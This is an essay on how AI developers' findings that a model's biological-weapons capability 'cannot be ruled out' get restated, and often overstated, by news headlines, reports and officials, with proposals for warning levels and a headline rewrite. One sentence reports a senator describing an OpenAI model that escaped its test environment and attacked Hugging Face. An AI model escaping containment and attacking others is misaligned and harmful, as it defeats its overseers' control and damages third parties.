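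Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has already been too reluctant to declare one threshold crossed, the one for AI that dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI itself. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz objected that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times.

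If METR was measuring the same thing, its estimate can't rule out a doubling. For known biological weapons, Anthropic responds to that kind of uncertainty by treating the threshold as crossed, but here it concluded that the model was below it. Anthropic's other reason in September, that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, may justify the difference. But one would also expect this difference if Anthropic declares a threshold crossed more readily when doing so requires little of it.

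A third view is that the precautions are simply good practice. Teran's *Risky Business*, written for the security nonprofit NTI, praised OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent as thoughtful and proactive. The decision rule supports this view, because an honest developer following it would often add safeguards before it had proof of the capability.

Safeguards alone can't settle whether a developer's risk warnings are marketing. They block paying customers, which counts somewhat against the marketing theory. But Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards let it offer the model to everyone, so they also help it sell a product that it describes as too dangerous to release without them.

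Independent testing is more useful, because outside testers should usually find less than a developer announced if it exaggerated, and more if it understated. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, used similar reasoning to defend Anthropic's hacking claims about Mythos Preview. The company had publicly demonstrated many software bugs and was working with major technology and security firms, so a false claim would have backfired quickly. AISI's later tests of the Astra models also count against the idea that OpenAI's August warning was empty publicity. In biology, nobody can publish a comparable demonstration, so exaggeration would be much harder to catch.

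Changes to the thresholds may also be a sign of understatement. Between its previous risk report and August 2026, Anthropic revised its thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research. A company might do this because the old wording was bad or because its models were about to cross the old threshold. Outsiders could test this by judging new models against both the old and new definitions. If models repeatedly crossed only the old ones, understatement would become the more likely explanation.

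A company could also have both motives. It would help most if developers published their probability for each capability, so that people could later compare them with the results of independent studies.

### Intermediate warning levels

One critic of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 traces part of the problem to how companies define thresholds. To conclude that a model has crossed a threshold such as CB-2, a company needs evidence that the model can help with nearly the whole process of making a weapon, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, some step is nearly always uncertain, and even an honest company will lean towards "not crossed". It may still add safeguards, as Anthropic did, but at its own discretion.

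The critic proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves in an uplift trial or how often people have to correct it. The company would commit in advance to the result that triggers each level and the safeguards that follow. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* presented a similar idea in early 2024, describing its study of 100 participants as a possible "tripwire". A worrying result would have called for caution and more testing, without establishing that the model was dangerous.

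Anthropic's bacteriophage trial shows how such a level might work. Graders estimated that, without AI, it would have taken 8.4 working days to reproduce the submissions of teams using Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 to reproduce those of teams using Claude Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had committed beforehand to a warning level of 10 days, only Mythos 5.2 would have triggered it. That commitment would have partly answered Mowshowitz's question about what sort of number would have changed the company's decision.

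But the teams' plans still scored poorly on feasibility, so it isn't clear that saving 15 days is more dangerous than saving 8.4. A measurable trigger makes it easy to tell whether a model has crossed the line, but harder to explain why crossing it matters. Discouragingly, Anthropic found even its existing capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. The triggers would also become less useful as tests became saturated, because every new model would set off the warning.

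Karnofsky objects more generally to rigid commitments about a future that companies can't predict well. If staff think a required safeguard is unreasonable, they may follow the wording of the rule and ignore its purpose. Burdensome requirements with little benefit can also turn people against safety work in general. He thinks that under the old policy, Anthropic may have neglected ordinary security improvements in favour of a few measures to prevent theft of the model.

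These objections are strongest against warning levels that trigger expensive measures. A mistaken warning does little harm if it leads a company to keep better records or pay for one more trial, and the decision rule already justifies such steps at low probabilities. Prompting a trial may be the better use of a warning level, because a company that already has its safeguards on would otherwise have little reason to run one.

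## How news reports and officials restate the finding

On 18 July 2025, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the business magazine Fortune published Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI had written in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence of that ability. Nolan did not report this until the sixth paragraph, so someone who read only the headline would wrongly believe that OpenAI had found such evidence.

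Nolan explained that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as having "high" capability for biological risk, then began the second paragraph with "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That would be true of any model that had reached the High level, because OpenAI defines the level that way. But OpenAI had only said that it was *treating* the agent as High, which doesn't show that the agent had reached that level.

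Nolan then wrote, citing OpenAI's framework, that terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons could become more likely and frequent. The article had moved in two sentences from a precaution to a capability, and then to possibly more attacks. Attacks would become more likely only if the model had the capability and the safeguards failed to contain it.

Most of the article is more careful than its headline. Nolan opened by saying that the product might "just maybe" help someone build a biological weapon, and quoted two OpenAI employees who admitted they weren't sure. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, but far more people see a headline than read as far as the sixth paragraph.

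### Other accounts of the same launch

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) appeared four days later and kept more of the uncertainty. Semafor wrote in the first sentence that the model "might raise" the risk, but left "might" out of the headline. It also kept OpenAI's verb, "treating", and wrote that the model "could potentially" help a novice. The article didn't mention the lack of definitive evidence, but a careful reader would still understand that the question was open.

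OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent *could help* a novice cause severe biological harm. In *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*, IBTimes UK wrote instead that there was no direct evidence that the model *had enabled* such harm. Nobody would expect evidence of that about a product that had only just launched, so the rewording removes the doubt about the model's ability. A few lines later, IBTimes UK wrote that internal tests and external audits had "confirmed the model's ability" to give step-by-step help.

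IBTimes UK also reported that Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, "told Fortune" something that, according to Nolan, he had posted on social media. This suggests that the outlet worked partly from Fortune's article, which is one way an early mistake can spread.

Teran, writing for NTI, stayed closest to the system card. Teran wrote that OpenAI believed there was a risk that the agent could help novices, and that it took precautions "even without definitive evidence of risk". The word "risk" is slightly inaccurate here, because OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of the *capability*. It had a good deal of evidence of a risk, since a fair chance that a model can help someone make a weapon is itself a risk. On its own, Teran's phrase could lead a reader to think that the tests had found nothing to worry about.

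### Whether reporters had good grounds

OpenAI did sound alarmed. Barak wrote that, based on the company's evaluations and those of its experts, "the risk is very real". He said the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

These statements are consistent, because Barak could call the risk real without knowing whether the model had the capability. Ice that looks thin is a real risk to anyone about to skate on it, even if it later turns out to be thick enough. But on a quick reading, "the risk is very real" sounds like a finding. IBTimes UK quoted Barak's dismissal of the sceptics without his admission of doubt, while Nolan quoted both.

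Fortune (2025) reported that in June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to "hit that level". A month later, OpenAI announced the first product with the High label. A reporter on a deadline could easily conclude that the forecast had come true.

All of this justified a worrying headline, such as one saying that ChatGPT agent *might* help novices make biological weapons. Nothing Barak or Heidecke said supports the claim that it "has the ability" to do so.

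### The opposite mistake

Barak was replying to people who think that biological risk "is not real" because models only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. He thought this might have been true in 2024 but was definitely no longer true. These people could also have quoted him selectively, since "We can't say for sure" on its own sounds like an admission that OpenAI had found nothing.

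Small studies can lead to the same mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier trials of AI help with biological weapons found little or no effect, and the results were generally not statistically significant. A headline writer could turn this into "AI doesn't help bioterrorists, studies find". But those trials had few participants, who may not have been representative, and the models they tested were soon out of date. Anthropic's later trial with Claude Opus 4 found substantial help, which shows why the earlier results were a poor reason to dismiss the risk.

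IBTimes UK's sentence about harm that the model "has enabled" could lead readers into either mistake. Readers who stopped there might think the product was safe because it hadn't yet hurt anyone, while those who continued would read that tests had confirmed the ability.

### How a warning about Claude Opus 4 lost its "might"

Several outlets reported a similar finding well two months earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Perrigo's headline in TIME was about the stricter safeguards, which did exist. Perrigo opened the article by saying that the latest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists" make biological weapons or start a pandemic. NBC DFW, a local television station in Texas, reported that Anthropic was acting as a precaution and had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Obsolete also made this point.

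*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025), published by the legal website Lawfare, describes Opus 4 as a "warning sign" that AI able to help build such weapons "is coming". Opus 4's test results are a reasonable basis for this forecast, and Adler could make it without deciding whether Opus 4 already had the capability.

The technology site Xataka On went further with the headline *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons*. In the headline, AI models make the weapons themselves, whereas Anthropic was worried about a person making one with a model's help. The article did quote Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, saying that the company wasn't sure whether the model was risky.

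The title of a personal newsletter dropped the "might" after a few more retellings. Coffey's *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons* responded to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which had quoted Kaplan's interview with TIME. Coffey's full title ends with "create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic", which also appears in Perrigo's opening sentence, but it replaces "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists" with "makes it easier for terrorists". Coffey described this as a prediction that had "quickly become a reality".

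Qualifications often disappear in long chains like this, even when most writers are careful. If each writer has an 80% chance of keeping the "might" and nobody restores it once dropped, it survives three retellings only about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). A writer can avoid this by going back to the developer's own words. Anthropic, for example, later described the protections on Opus 4 as a precautionary decision, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out the danger.

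### One sentence from the International AI Safety Report

Many organisations summarised the *International AI Safety Report* at about the same time, so it is a good test of how summaries treat a qualification. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published on 3 February, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues wrote that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

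This is accurate, and the biology chapter has a box that explains each company's position. For OpenAI, it mentions the lack of definitive evidence. For Google DeepMind, it explains that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, which led the company to add protections. An update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had been similarly cautious in October, stating that AI "could soon assist" people to develop biological weapons but that the evidence was limited and contested.

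In the 2026 executive summary, though, Bengio and colleagues left out "meaningfully" and wrote that the companies could not exclude the possibility that their models could "assist" novices. Nearly any chatbot can assist a novice a little, for instance by explaining what a virus is, so no company could rule that out, and the thresholds aren't about help that small.

Organisations that copied the sentence kept its meaning. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), used the full sentence, including "meaningfully". Vietnam Investment Review reprinted the release's sentence word for word, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy brief, used nearly the same wording. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) dropped "meaningfully" but still described the companies as "unable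 to rule out the possibility". The Irish Examiner ran the same text under a heading about companies introducing safeguards.

Paraphrases of the finding often left out that testing had not settled the question. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* kept some of the uncertainty, saying that AI's technical information "could potentially lower barriers for misuse" and that developers had added safeguards "in response". *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, in the magazine Security Management, said developers added the safeguards "to try to prevent this type of abuse". That correctly states the safeguards' purpose, but it omits that the companies were unsure whether the models could give that much help.

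Two lawyers wrote on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, that AI systems "can also help enable the creation of biological and chemical threats". They had some basis for this, as Bengio and colleagues also state flatly that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers". Researchers have shown that models can explain laboratory procedures and find errors in them. It is not yet known whether this help would enable a beginner to make a working weapon, and that uncertainty is easily left out of a one-sentence summary. The lawyers did add that the effect on real-world risk remained substantially uncertain.

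The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources avoided the difficulty in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, by using a different example of malicious use, cyberattacks, for which there is more direct evidence.

The worst restatement comes from an anonymous website and is useful only as an example. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* correctly quotes the companies as saying they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could assist novices. Two paragraphs later, it says "the companies themselves concluded it could". Both passages appear under the heading "The Models They Couldn't Release", although the companies had released all of the models.

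Part of the confusion may come from the word "could", which can mean "might" ("it could rain tomorrow") or "was able to" ("she could swim at the age of four"). A developer that writes "we cannot rule out that the model could help" is using the first meaning, but a reader who remembers only "the model could help" can easily take it in the second. IBTimes UK's statement that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts" has the same ambiguity. Writers can avoid the problem by using "might" for a possibility and "can" for a demonstrated ability.

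### What officials have said

Some politicians have made stronger statements than most newspapers, but it is hard to trace these to a finding that a capability could not be ruled out. An official who overstates what AI can do may be relying on a demonstration, a forecast or a conversation with an expert, in which case any mistake is not a misreading of "cannot rule out".

US Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing on 30 July 2026 that "AI can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons". According to the transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (Cantwell, 2026), she had just spoken about an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. She did not mention any developer's biology tests.

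Part of what Cantwell said has other support. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers used a biological foundation model, an AI system trained on biological data, to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria. The model was a specialised tool, not a chatbot. "AI can design viruses" is therefore true in at least one case, but adding "biological weapons" goes well beyond that case. Cantwell may have overstated the evidence, but there is no sign that she misread a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability.

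The senator's question had treated several steps as one. A witness named Ramzanali replied that what the models can do is only one question, and that "a whole host of other things" would also have to happen, such as getting hold of biological agents. He still took the danger seriously, and worried that the government wasn't looking at every part of the process.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, concluded in June that evidence that AI contributes to weapons risks for novices had grown since March. That conclusion traces back to a forecast. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. The *Complete guide to the California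 Report on Frontier AI Policy* sets the two passages side by side.

That is a fair use of the forecast, because evidence can grow without settling the question. The California State Senate then quoted the conclusion in a press release for SB 53, a bill on AI safety, and added that leading companies "acknowledge" increasing risks of catastrophic damage. This is also fair, because a rising chance that a model has a dangerous capability means a rising risk if nothing else has changed.

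The press was less careful with the same material. TIME, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, cited new evidence that AI "is on the cusp of letting novices create biological threats". TIME kept "on the cusp" but changed "meaningfully help" to "letting", which is a stronger claim, because AI could meaningfully help novices who still couldn't create a biological threat.

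Lawmakers have also heard from people outside government. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that multiple companies "have stated their frontier models pose updated risks of enabling biological threats". This probably refers to companies' statements that year that they could not rule out the capability. The paper does not say that the companies had found it, but "updated risks" is so vague that a member of Congress couldn't tell whether they had found it or had become less sure that their models lacked it.

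At a House hearing in December 2025, a biosecurity researcher testified that some of the information AI models provide "could potentially enable a bad actor" to carry out an attack. The written version, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025), also describes companies as running evaluations "to determine how much uplift their models provide". This overstates what most of their tests do, which is check only whether a model is too weak to be dangerous. A legislator who took the description literally might read a "High" label as a measurement of how much the model would help an attacker.

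Other official statements were hedged. In a New York State Senate press release, legislators promoting the RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety, cited the previous *International AI Safety Report* as warning that "near-future" systems "may" result in biological attacks. A British minister referred to "the potential for AI to help users develop chemical and biological weapons" in a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

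Parallel Parliament (2026) also records a more frightening warning, made in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026. The speaker said that individuals might develop biological weapons capable of killing millions, or even of destroying all life on Earth. The speaker was citing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was writing about the risks of "powerful AI" that could arise in future. Amodei may or may not be right, but neither he nor the speaker had mistaken an inconclusive test for a finding.

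In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen for dangerous orders. They wrote that there was "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode" (Fortune, 2026). Companies that sell synthetic DNA, such as Twist Bioscience, also signed. The letter shows that people can ask for a law because of a possible risk without claiming that the capability already exists.

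Official statements have been harder to trace to their sources since September 2026, when Anthropic published cases of scientists who hid their identities and used its models for worrying research. An official who now says that people are seeking AI's help with dangerous biology may be referring to those cases.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is careful about capability in its headline, which continues "that could have supported biological weapons". But the summary beneath it overstates motive by attributing the research to "bad actors", though Anthropic had not asserted that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

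### What research on news and readers has found

Research on how qualifications get lost in news reports goes back much further for health than for AI. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and the news stories that followed.

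A third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. If both kinds of release got equal coverage, about two-thirds of the exaggerated stories would have followed an exaggerated release. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, but the obvious explanation is that journalists repeated claims from the releases.

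The press release for the *International AI Safety Report* kept the qualification, and so did the outlets that followed its wording. Outlets that follow a developer's wording would also repeat its errors. For example, a journalist who accurately quoted the summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, in which Anthropic judged that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities, would have reported an established capability.

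A qualification further down an article doesn't fully correct a misleading headline. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) gave people articles with either misleading or accurate headlines. The misleading headlines changed what people remembered and inferred, even though everyone could read the full article. The paper attributes this partly to readers' difficulty in correcting a first impression. Nolan's sixth paragraph may therefore have helped less than it should have, even for people who read that far.

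Readers also misjudge qualifications that are left in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested these words on people in 24 countries. People generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the words more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to them.

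Those experiments did not include "cannot rule out", which is harder to interpret because it has no agreed range of probabilities. If readers also take this phrase to mean a probability closer to 50% than the developer intends, they will be much too worried when the developer thinks the capability is unlikely, and not worried enough when the developer thinks it is probable. Even a rough estimate, such as "we think the chance is between 10% and 30%", would help prevent both errors.

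If the developer hasn't published a number, journalists can ask for one and say so in their report if the company declines to answer.

### Rewriting a headline

The smallest fix to Fortune's headline is replacing "has the ability to" with "might", which also makes it three words shorter, so limited space doesn't justify the original wording. A fuller rewrite could include who might get the help and what OpenAI did about it.

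| | Fortune, 18 July 2025 | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development | OpenAI warns that ChatGPT Agent might help beginners make bioweapons, and adds safeguards |
| First sentence | A list of office tasks the product makes easier, ending "and, just maybe, build a biological weapon" | OpenAI has put stricter safeguards on its new ChatGPT Agent because the underlying model might give beginners meaningful help in making a biological or chemical weapon, though the company has no definitive evidence that it can. |

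The new headline is two words shorter than the original and still alarming. It keeps "warns" because OpenAI did warn people. "Meaningful" didn't fit, so it goes in the first sentence to make clear that the worry is about more than textbook facts.

The rewrite also mentions the lack of definitive evidence in the first sentence instead of the sixth paragraph, because other outlets are likely to copy the opening and an editor short of space will usually cut from the bottom. The phrase "the underlying model" matters because OpenAI was unsure what the model could do without safeguards, while customers would use a product that had them. The rewrite gives no estimate of how likely an attack is, because OpenAI gave none.

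The second sentence could then be Barak's statement that "the risk is very real", so that nobody takes the missing evidence as an all-clear.

For some other results, reporters should write "can" instead of "might." A reporter covering the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, should write that the model can break into a hardened network, and should mention in the same sentence that the model's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.
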